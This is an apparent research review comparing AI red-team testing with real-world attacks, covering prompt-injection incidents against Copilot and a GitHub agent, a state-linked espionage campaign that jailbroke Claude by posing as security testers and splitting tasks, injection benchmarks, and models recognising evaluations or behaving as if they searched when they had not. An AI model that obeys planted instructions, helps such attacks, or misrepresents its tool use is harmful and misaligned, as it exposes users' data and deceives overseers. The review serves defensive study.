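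1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the employee. This got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for relevant material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put private data into the web address of an image.
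4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

The employee didn't have to click on anything. Each step depended on the one before, and the attack had to get past several defences in turn. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

In May 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They posted a bug report in a public project and included instructions for the agent in it. When the project's owner asked the agent to look through the bug reports, it followed the instructions, read the owner's private projects and published information from them in the public project. The agent had permission to do each of these things, so ordinary access controls did not stop it.

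Chang and colleagues examined six documented attacks, one of which planted a rule in Copilot's long-term memory. A defence might restrict what a stranger's email can make the assistant do, but once the rule is in memory, the assistant may treat it as trusted guidance in a later conversation. They conclude that an assistant with long-term memory also needs controls on what it stores and reuses.

In August, Townsend (2026) reported on a more recent demonstration in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*. The technique, called Cryptographic Context Injection, encrypts malicious instructions, which the system then decrypts inside a trusted execution environment, a shielded part of a computer. The instructions would appear as scrambled characters to a filter that checked only the incoming text.

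Researchers, not criminals, carried out these attacks. The attacks prove that particular products had exploitable flaws, but they are not evidence that anyone used those flaws to harm a customer. We also can't tell from them how common such flaws are, because researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works than one that fails.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Threat-intelligence reports describe what real attackers did. Many of the cases involve people using AI to attack someone else, but these attackers still have to get past the model's safeguards, so their methods are evidence about real jailbreaks.

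The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's original account, the group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing its defences. They also divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

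*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains how the group automated the rest. The group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a computer equipped for penetration testing and connected it to freely available hacking tools, so that Claude could run the tools, read the results and choose what to do next. Claude surveyed the targets' networks, exploited weaknesses, moved from machine to machine and collected data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

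The group's individual techniques were mostly ordinary. Guru and colleagues counted 30, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Dozens of attackers they rated medium risk had used a similar number. Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum risk score because it had built software that let the model link the techniques into a whole operation with little human help.

A study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 found that about 67 per cent had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5 per cent had used it to move between machines inside a network. The median account had used it for 16 techniques. Most of these people therefore used Claude to prepare attacks, and few used it inside a victim's network.

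Guru and colleagues rated 33 per cent of accounts from the first half of the year as medium risk or higher, and 56 per cent of those from the second half. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also chose well-documented accounts, so the percentages may not apply to all the accounts that Anthropic banned. The score measures how worrying an attacker's use of Claude was, not whether the attack succeeded.

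### What attackers did in 2026

By September 2026, the approach used in the espionage campaign had spread to every kind of attacker that Anthropic investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by governments, criminal groups and individuals between December 2025 and August 2026. Some built their own software to direct the model, while others downloaded free frameworks for much the same purpose.

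A group linked to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Criminals associated with the group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all the work. A French-speaking political activist targeted 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets, and got into at least 14.

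Anthropic says that none of these operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. They used stolen passwords, known software flaws and fake emails, but AI let one person do work that would once have needed a team. OpenAI had similarly reported in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to their old methods to work faster. But more automation didn't always mean more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic describes.

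In other cases, AI systems were the target. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking companies planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system. These made the system reveal its credentials, including the company's API keys for several AI providers. (An API key is a code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense.) The criminal used the stolen keys to continue the attack, then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed.

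This was a successful prompt injection by a real criminal. Other attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from services built on LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to different models. In both attacks, the instructions probably went straight to the target and never appeared on a public page, in which case the web scans could not have found them. The crude injections on websites are therefore a poor guide to what a criminal will try against a chosen company.

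Google's reports also show a change between February and May 2026. In February, Google (2026) said it had not seen government-backed hackers directly attack leading models or generative AI products, but it had often seen private companies try to copy models by collecting their answers. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers still had no breakthrough method for getting past the core safeguards of leading models, so they were attacking the software around them. Some published malicious "skills" for the agent framework OpenClaw. A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM's code and used it to steal passwords and keys from the computers of people who installed it. Attacks like these don't need a jailbreak, because the victim installs the attacker's code.

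Google's next report, in September, described an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud account and then used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials. The whole operation took less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. In November, Google reported that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to groups of autonomous agents.

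### What the companies can see

Anthropic finds misuse of its own models through its detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. It is more likely to miss attackers who look like ordinary customers, and it can't detect what someone does with a downloaded model on their own computer. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. They show what some attackers can do, but they can't be used to estimate how often people misuse Claude.

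Google's September report also drew on the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins, as CyberInsider notes. Mandiant's investigations let Google find attacks that used another company's model. In May, Google described criminals who had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw and had probably used AI, though probably not Gemini, to develop it. The evidence for AI use was the style of the code, which included tidy explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google has high confidence in this conclusion, but code style is weaker evidence than a record of the conversation with the model.

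No single company sees a whole operation. The Russian group Anthropic described also hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to send malware to guests. Microsoft had described that method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic reported how the group used AI. Anthropic can also watch people produce propaganda, but it has to rely on outside research to learn whether anyone read it. Most of the propaganda it found had little or no real audience.

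The companies also have a commercial interest in how they present these cases. An alarming report can help sell security products, and Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces its November findings together with a Gemini-based product for defending against such attacks. Anthropic reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says that Mythos has safeguards that greatly limit its ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may explain this finding, but attackers may also have used those models less or hidden their activity better.

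A company's reports that criminals got past its safeguards are more credible, since it gains little by inventing them. Outsiders can also check some of the details. Anthropic published internet addresses that the attackers had used. Its investigation of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from an outside research group, which independently confirmed who was involved.

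### How attackers get access

None of the attackers in these cases is known to have used gradients. In the list of observed techniques at the end of Google's May report, the only kind of jailbreak is telling the model a false story, usually one in which the user or the model is an expert. For example, one group told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. In November 2025, Google reported that attackers were posing as students. The Android malware PROMPTSPY contained a prewritten prompt that gave Gemini a harmless role before asking it to help control the victim's phone.

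When a model objects, attackers often change the request. The operator in the Central African Republic had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political element, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. The operator also wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused to help, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Both were adaptive attacks that took no technical skill.

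Attackers put more technical effort into getting accounts. Google found one China-linked group trying to use a public script that registers premium AI accounts, passes the identity checks and immediately cancels. Another group used software that combines many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into one service. A ban matters less to a group with a steady supply of accounts, so limits on the number of tries may stop an ordinary user long before they stop such a group.

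Other attackers steal their access. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the real owners'. One of the ShinyHunters criminals used a key taken from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. SecurityBrief describes a case from Google's September report in which an attacker found an exposed GitHub access token, used it to enter a company's cloud account and switched on AI services there. The attacker then asked for more graphics processors, presumably at the company's expense.

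Criminals also sell stolen access to AI systems, and they cheat each other in the process. One group claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic passwords and sold them to other resellers.

The published cases contain less evidence about open models. An underground service called Xanthorox claimed to have its own model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial ones. The trade in stolen keys also suggests that many attackers consider commercial models worth stealing access to. But most of this evidence comes from companies that sell access to closed models, and they are unlikely to see what people do with a downloaded one. If an attacker used an open model's gradients to develop a prompt for a closed one, the closed model's owner would see only the finished prompt and might not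 be able to tell how it was made.

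## How closely do red-team tests resemble real attacks?

Red-team tests are harsher than real attacks in some respects and milder in others. In the table below, a test is harsher if it gives the red team advantages that real attackers usually lack, and milder if it leaves out something real attackers use.

| Feature | Typical red-team test | Observed attacks | Test compared with life |
|---|---|---|---|
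| Goal | Get a forbidden answer or trigger one chosen action | Steal data, money or credentials, spy, disrupt | Milder |
| Access | An account, sometimes with the weights or with safeguards off | Ordinary, bulk-registered or stolen accounts | Similar or harsher |
| Skill | From replaying old attacks to specialists inventing new ones | From copied phrases to state-backed groups | Static tests milder, expert tests harsher than most attacks |
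| Budget | A fixed number of tries or hours | Up to the attacker, and sometimes at a victim's expense | Varies |
| Number of steps | Often one message or one conversation | Whole operations, from break-in to theft | Milder |
| Ordinary software flaws | Usually out of scope | Known flaws, stolen passwords, malicious packages | Milder |
| Active defenders | Usually none | Monitoring, bans and security staff | Harsher |
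| Cost of getting caught | None | Lost accounts, exposed methods, possible arrest | Harsher |

These differences don't cancel out, because they can make a contest overstate one risk and miss another. A contest participant can send an assistant hundreds of malicious emails without losing an account, so the results may overstate how easily an outsider could hijack it. The contest also doesn't test whether a thief could bypass the assistant and log in with a stolen password.

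Researchers often assume that attackers have more access than they really do, according to a survey of 271 practitioners cited in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026). Even black-box tests can overstate what attackers can achieve. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that black-box attacks on image classifiers were less effective against live cloud services than earlier studies had suggested. Those studies had reported success rates above 95 per cent with fewer than 1,000 queries, and the paper attributed the difference to common mistakes in the research.

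Active defenders can also deprive attackers of feedback. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detector, whose first layers block attempts to send many queries. Few messages reach the deep-learning model in the last layer, and the final decision combines the results of several layers and comes after a delay. An attacker who tries a thousand variations may never find out which ones worked. A chatbot's provider can't hide as much, because users have to see the answers, but it could delay a ban so that the user doesn't know which message caused it.

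Testers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which leaves out time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. An attacker with little time might prefer the third-place team's approach. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

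Tests of agents can also be too mild. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most of them use a fixed attack. Popular benchmarks also test one agent at a time, so they can't show whether a hijacked agent would pass malicious instructions to others.

### What the standard benchmarks leave out

To find out which kinds of attack public benchmarks cover, Iyer and colleagues started with 932 papers published between 2023 and 2026. They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extract every attack on models already in use. The papers often used different names for the same attack. They referred to GCG, for example, in 29 ways. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 2,521 groups of attacks.

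They then built a grid with 24 cells. Its four rows are the attacker's possible goals: getting past safety training, hijacking the system or its tools, extracting information and disrupting the service. Its six columns are ways of getting around a defence, such as persuasion, disguised text or instructions planted in outside content.

The three main benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells. HarmBench covers four, two of them only partly, and all four concern safety training. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark for agents, cover planted instructions that hijack tools or extract information. Iyer and colleagues state that the three benchmarks have no cells in common, but their table puts AgentDojo and InjecAgent in the same two cells, so only HarmBench has no overlap with the others. Adding three more benchmarks didn't fill any more cells.

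Attempts to get past safety training account for about 84 per cent of the attack mentions that the researchers placed in the grid. Their share of distinct attacks has fallen as research on agents has grown, from 92 per cent in late 2023 to 74 per cent in early 2026.

None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption. One published attack makes reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens, which the model's owner has to pay for. An ordinary success rate would not detect this attack, because the model still gives the right answer. Another attack cuts a service to 1 per cent of its capacity with five requests a minute. Iyer and colleagues propose that a disruption benchmark record tokens, time and cost, and specify how many requests the attacker can send.

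Disruption was also the most common apparent aim of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages, though their counts don't show that it does much damage.

The benchmarks cover a quarter of the cells, but not necessarily a quarter of the risk. The count gives every cell equal weight, although one contains 125 types of attack and another contains one. If each type of attack counted equally, the benchmarks would cover about 80 per cent. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because researchers' neglect may be the only reason a cell is nearly empty. Neither measure accounts for how often attacks happen or how much harm they do. One of the six columns consists of attacks on a model's internals, many of which an ordinary customer of a closed model couldn't carry out.

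The sorting is also imperfect. People checked 200 of Gemini's classifications and found 92 per cent correct. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the same cell as Gemini 80.5 per cent of the time. The grid lists no attacks that use planted instructions to extract information, yet two of the benchmarks test such attacks, and EchoLeak used one against a real product. Gemini or the researchers probably filed them under hijacking.

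The finding about service disruption is more reliable because the researchers matched the benchmarks to the grid by reading the benchmarks' documentation. The lead researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, a security company that could benefit if people believe existing tests are inadequate. They acknowledge that private test suites may cover more of the grid.

### Should tests copy what attackers do?

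Apruzzese and colleagues think researchers should pay more attention to how real attackers behave. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then examined phishing pages that a security company's deep-learning detector had been unsure about. There were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks.

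They conclude that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that threat models should include the cost of an attack, in people's time as well as computing. On this view, a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still useful, because such attackers are more common. They also reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in money.

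*Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) bases its threat model on this argument, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for systems that detect network intrusions. The argument also fits the published cases of language model misuse, none of which involved gradients.

But the phishing evidence leaves out the most successful attacks, because the researchers looked at pages that had made the detector uncertain. A page that made the detector confident it was safe would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues admit "we cannot prove it (yet)" when discussing whether real attackers compute gradients, and they call for better ways to recognise gradient-based attacks afterwards.

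Other researchers want tests to assume the strongest possible attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Its attacks got past seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Nasr and colleagues apply the same standard to language models and object to any artificial limit on the attacker's computing power.

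This side's best argument is that attackers adapt. If simple tricks work, criminals have no reason to use anything better, so their behaviour shows only the easiest way past today's defences. Once a company blocks those tricks, some attackers will look for others. Even then, they may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could run a search like GCG's with random changes instead, and Hofer and colleagues found that random changes worked at least as well as gradients on one small model.

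What attackers can do on a given budget also changes quickly. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, gives an example in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Models from late 2025 completed an average of 34 per cent of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. By spring 2026, the newest models could complete all of it on the same budget, a change that a test copying the attackers of 2025 would miss. The ESRB concludes that banks now have to take many more kinds of attacker seriously.

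### Expected harm and worst case

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Copying observed attackers helps to estimate expected harm (the damage a system will suffer in an ordinary year), while assuming the strongest attacker helps to find the worst case.

For each kind of attack *a*, let *n* be the number of attempts a year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the damage from a success. Then

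expected harm = Σₐ nₐ pₐ dₐ

worst-case success rate = max pₐ, over every attack the assumed attacker could carry out

Suppose the office email assistant receives 10,000 crude injections a year. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance of working and does $500 of damage if it works, so the expected harm is $5,000 a year. A skilled attacker would succeed half the time and do $2 million of damage with each success, but nobody knows how often one will try.

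The company can afford only one of two filters. Filter A stops 99 per cent of the crude attacks that would otherwise have worked, but it stops no skilled attacks. Filter B halves the skilled attacker's chance of success but doesn't affect crude attacks.

| Filter | Worst-case success rate | Yearly saving if a skilled attack comes once in 1,000 years | Yearly saving if it comes once in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
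| A | 50% | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| B | 25% | $500 | $50,000 |

Filter B would do better in a worst-case test, and filter A would do better in a test that copied the observed attacks. The right choice depends on how often skilled attackers try, which neither test measures. Estimating that rate from experience would also take a long time, because a year without a skilled attack has a probability of about 90 per cent if such attacks come once in ten years and 99.9 per cent if they come once in 1,000 years.

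Severity ratings don't provide the missing number. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rates threats to language-model systems by likelihood and impact, but it uses standard scoring scales and assumes the target already has the weakness.

The number of attempts may also change after a filter is added, because some attackers will give up and others will improve their methods. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) accounts for this in its threat model by letting the mix of attacks depend on the defence. It models ordinary users separately, so that a filter can't score well just by blocking everyone.

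*Reality Check* recommends combining red teaming with field testing, which involves observing people as they use a system normally. Red teaming would identify possible failures, and field testing would measure how common they are. This should work well for failures that ordinary users cause by accident, but rare, deliberate attacks might never occur during a field test.

### How banks imitate their likely attackers

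European banks have a procedure for basing tests on real adversaries. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published it in May 2018 under the name TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a test works like this:

1. The bank lists its critical functions, such as payments, and the people and systems that support them.
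2. An outside intelligence company works out who is likely to attack this particular bank, why and by what methods. It also looks for useful information that an attacker could find, such as leaked passwords.
3. The bank selects at least three scenarios from the intelligence company's suggestions. Between them, they must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information.
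4. A red team attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control group at the bank knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real attack.
5. The red team and the security staff write separate reports, then go through the attack together. Nobody gives the bank a pass or fail mark.

TIBER tests cover several features of real attacks that most AI tests leave out, including ordinary software flaws, long chains of steps and defenders who don't know the attack is an exercise. They are still milder than real attacks in some ways. Real attackers may prepare for months and can break the law, while the testers have a deadline and legal limits. To compensate, the control group can give testers a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, if they get stuck. The group has to record this help and shouldn't switch off security controls for them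 or hand over the target.

A TIBER test can also include attacks that nobody has seen. One of the three scenarios can be a "scenario-X", based on methods that the intelligence company expects in future. Most of the test still has to follow the intelligence on observed behaviour.

For the office assistant, the intelligence company might identify a criminal group that steals API keys and another that plants instructions in email. The testers could try to steal the unpublished accounts in one scenario, change the payment details on invoices in another and make the assistant unusable in a third. If the assistant ignored the malicious emails, the control group could give the testers an employee's account to continue from.

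No test of this kind on an AI system seems to have been published. But TIBER reports are confidential, so a bank may have included an AI assistant in a test without announcing it. Some AI red teams, including Google's, already use threat intelligence to choose what to simulate. The security company Group-IB advertises AI red teaming combined with real-time threat intelligence, though an advertisement is weak evidence of how closely its tests follow real adversaries.

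Red teams can also build scenarios from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI compiled by the US research organisation MITRE from real cases and demonstrations. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes combining it with MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. A test might start with a poisoned document that hijacks an agent, then continue with stolen credentials and the theft of a database. Combining the catalogues makes a scenario more realistic, but neither identifies who is likely to attack a given company.

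TIBER would suit a company's own assistant better than a general-purpose model, because its threat intelligence has to be about a particular target. A full test also takes too long to repeat for every new model. EU law requires the most important banks to undergo threat-led tests at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). An assistant could run on several models in that time.

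### A benchmark built from live web pages

A less resource-intensive way to make tests realistic is to collect and reuse real attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started with web pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A detector and a set of suspicious phrases picked out about 1.15 million candidates. Three language models then voted twice on each distinct page, and the researchers kept pages with at least four of the six votes. They replaced private details but left the injections unchanged.

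After further checks, 32,187 of these pages remained, and the researchers added 6,488 from an earlier benchmark. Each page has an otherwise identical copy without the injection, which lets testers measure false alarms.

At least 5,598 of the live injections were in shared documents or messages, which a public web archive can't reach. At least 399, or more than 1 per cent, tried to steal data, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in the search by Khodayari and colleagues. The two studies may define data theft differently. The benchmark's proportions also depend on which pages the agent visited and which attacks the detector recognised. Some of the injections may be researchers' own experiments.

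The researchers used 1,024 tasks to test agents running on seven models. They first tried each injection in its original form. If it failed, an automated attacker revised it, for up to 64 attempts in all. For five of the models, the table shows the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Original injection | After revision | After revision, when the goal was to change the answer | After revision, when the goal was an action |
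|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The original injections give some idea of how an agent handles today's attacks, while the revised ones are closer to a worst case. The models also rank differently on the two sets. Kimi K2 resisted the original injections better than Claude Sonnet 5 but was about three times as vulnerable to the revised ones.

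The automated attacker had help that someone planting text on a web page normally wouldn't. After each failure, it received feedback on which parts of the goal the agent had not met, and another model studied the agent's behaviour to explain why. The researchers reset everything between attempts, so failures had no consequences. But a real attacker could get much of the same help by buying access to the agent and practising in private before publishing the page. The injection would then have to work on someone else's agent, with a different task and perhaps different safeguards.

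The low success rates for the original injections depend partly on how the researchers defined success. In this experiment, an attack counted as successful only if it achieved a goal that a program could check. In a separate test, another model judged whether the agent had followed the injection at all. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the injection on at least 19.74 per cent of pages, even though it had correctly identified the injections on those pages when Chen and colleagues asked it to look for them.

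## Does red teaming before release predict what happens afterwards?

A red-team result has predictive validity if it predicts what people later observe when the system is in use. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares red teaming to drug trials, which often measure a stand-in for the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks. The stand-in is useful only if it predicts the real outcome in the patients who will take the drug. Similarly, a developer needs to know whether a system that resists a red team will also resist criminals.

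### What proof would look like

To test whether red teaming predicts real attacks, researchers would need pre-release scores for many systems, each measured on the version that the developer released, and a record of what attackers achieved afterwards. The record would have to cover the same length of time and use the same definition of success for every system. It would also have to include failed attempts, because popular products attract more attacks. Red teaming would have predictive validity if the systems with worse scores suffered more successful attacks per attempt.

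Testing whether red-teaming scores predict outcomes after release would take more than a handful of systems. With ten, the correlation between scores and outcomes would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Few companies release leading models, and one company's successive models tend to resemble each other, so independent cases accumulate slowly. The scores should also predict better than assuming that each new model will do as well as the last one, which requires no testing.

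*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to this design. It compares OpenAI's forecasts with what the company's models later did in ChatGPT, but it covers ordinary conversations, not attacks.

### Why the record is hard to compile

Developers repair the flaws that testers find, so a system that looks worse in testing can be safer after release. Suppose two systems have ten flaws each. A good red team finds eight in the first, a weaker team finds two in the second, and the developers fix every flaw found. The first system is then released with two flaws and the second with eight. Such repairs are a main purpose of testing. For example, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes government testers who identified specific vulnerabilities and helped the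 company improve its wider approach to security. A developer may also hold back a model that does badly, which leaves no later record to compare with the test.

Many successful attacks go undetected. Someone who gets a forbidden answer has no reason to report it, and a company with poor monitoring may appear to have fewer problems than one that monitors carefully. Outsiders have even less evidence. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks on AI systems, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

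Products also change after release. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that when the security companies SPLX and NeuralTrust attacked OpenAI's GPT-5, their success rate was 89 per cent at first and below 1 per cent after two weeks of patching. Comparing pre-release results with the first figure would lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing them with the second. If the testers reran the same attacks, the fall may show only that OpenAI had blocked those attacks. Several versions of a system can also share one name before release. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, thank three outside organisations for red teaming "various versions" of Anthropic's filters.

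A forecast based on the hours an expert needed to invent a jailbreak may be right on the day of release, but it is out of date once the jailbreak is published and attackers can copy it.

### Forecasts checked against real use

Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying to the user about using a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, then had the same grader check a sample of its real conversations once it was released. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total, from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

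The researchers also tested a method closer to red teaming. OpenAI runs each new model on a set of "challenging prompts", real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. For nine kinds of forbidden content, the researchers checked whether results on these prompts correctly predicted if the problem would be more or less common in real use than with the previous model.

| Method | Direction correct, all changes | Direction correct, changes of at least 1.5 times |
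|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 16 of 27 | 7 of 13 |
| Simulated conversations | 20 of 27 | 12 of 13 |

The challenging prompts did little better than chance, which would get about half right. Three of their 11 misses were for extremist content, where all four models had a failure rate of 0.0 per cent, so the test could not detect any change. In real use, the rate of extremist content rose from about 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6.

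This is evidence against using a static test to forecast everyday failures. It is weaker evidence about skilled red teams, which adapt their attacks, and about determined attackers, who make up a small part of ChatGPT's traffic. A test that poorly predicts how often ordinary users see hateful content could still be good at predicting whether a criminal can get help with malware.

The researchers also used the simulated conversations to estimate how common each problem would be. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. Some of that agreement probably arose because certain problems are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories,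 but no better on average. It was more useful where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer in 8 of the 11 such categories.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove. Their method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but they established this only after the release.

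The researchers registered their first predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the method and registered new ones about six weeks later, before looking at the results. They corrected two mistakes after seeing them. The final figures are therefore weaker evidence than a forecast left unchanged after release, although the researchers disclose each change.

Rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, so no single estimate made before release could have been accurate for the whole period. OpenAI changed the models' system prompts during that time, which may partly explain the variation.

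Outsiders can't normally use a company's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64 per cent of the time. That accuracy is modest, but an independent tester could make such forecasts for any company's chatbot.

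### When a model recognises a test

If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, forecasts based on those tests could be wrong. To find out how easy tests are to recognise, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Many of the evaluations were recognisable from their format, such as an exam-style question. Simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real use.

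A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested unless prompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it believed it was being evaluated. They found such signs in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases in two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

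None of these evaluations was a jailbreak contest, and a model's suspicion that it is being tested could raise or lower the attack success rate a red team measures. If the model becomes more cautious, the measured rate will be too low. But a model might also comply more readily if it believes that nothing it does is real. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they were security testers, and one participant in Gray Swan's injection contest broke nine models by telling the models they were in a simulation. A red team can reduce the problem by making its tasks look like ordinary work.

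### Forecasting the worst prompt

A released model receives far more messages than any red team can send. Even a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million.

Predicting the success rate over many attempts from the average for one attempt can also be inaccurate. VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with 100. If every task had the same 4.7 per cent chance on each independent attempt, the success rate with 100 attempts would have been about 99 per cent. A better forecast has to allow for some attacks being much more likely to work than others.

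In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict a model's behaviour after release by concentrating on the most dangerous prompts in a test. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it will show the forbidden behaviour. A prompt that never elicits the behaviour in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The researchers could measure such small values because they had access to the model's token probabilities, which let them calculate the chance of a particular reply without waiting for it to appear.

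Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. As n grows, Q(n) rises, because a larger collection of prompts is likely to include a more dangerous one. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare extremes, suggests how fast it should rise. Jones and colleagues assume that the most dangerous prompts follow a standard pattern called a Gumbel tail, which gives

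−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. They estimate the constants from the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then use the formula to calculate Q(n) for a much larger n.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the most dangerous prompt in 100 works once in 1,000,000 tries and the most dangerous in 1,000 works once in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, or by a third. According to the formula, it will fall by a third again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

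| Number of prompts | How often the most dangerous prompt should work |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |

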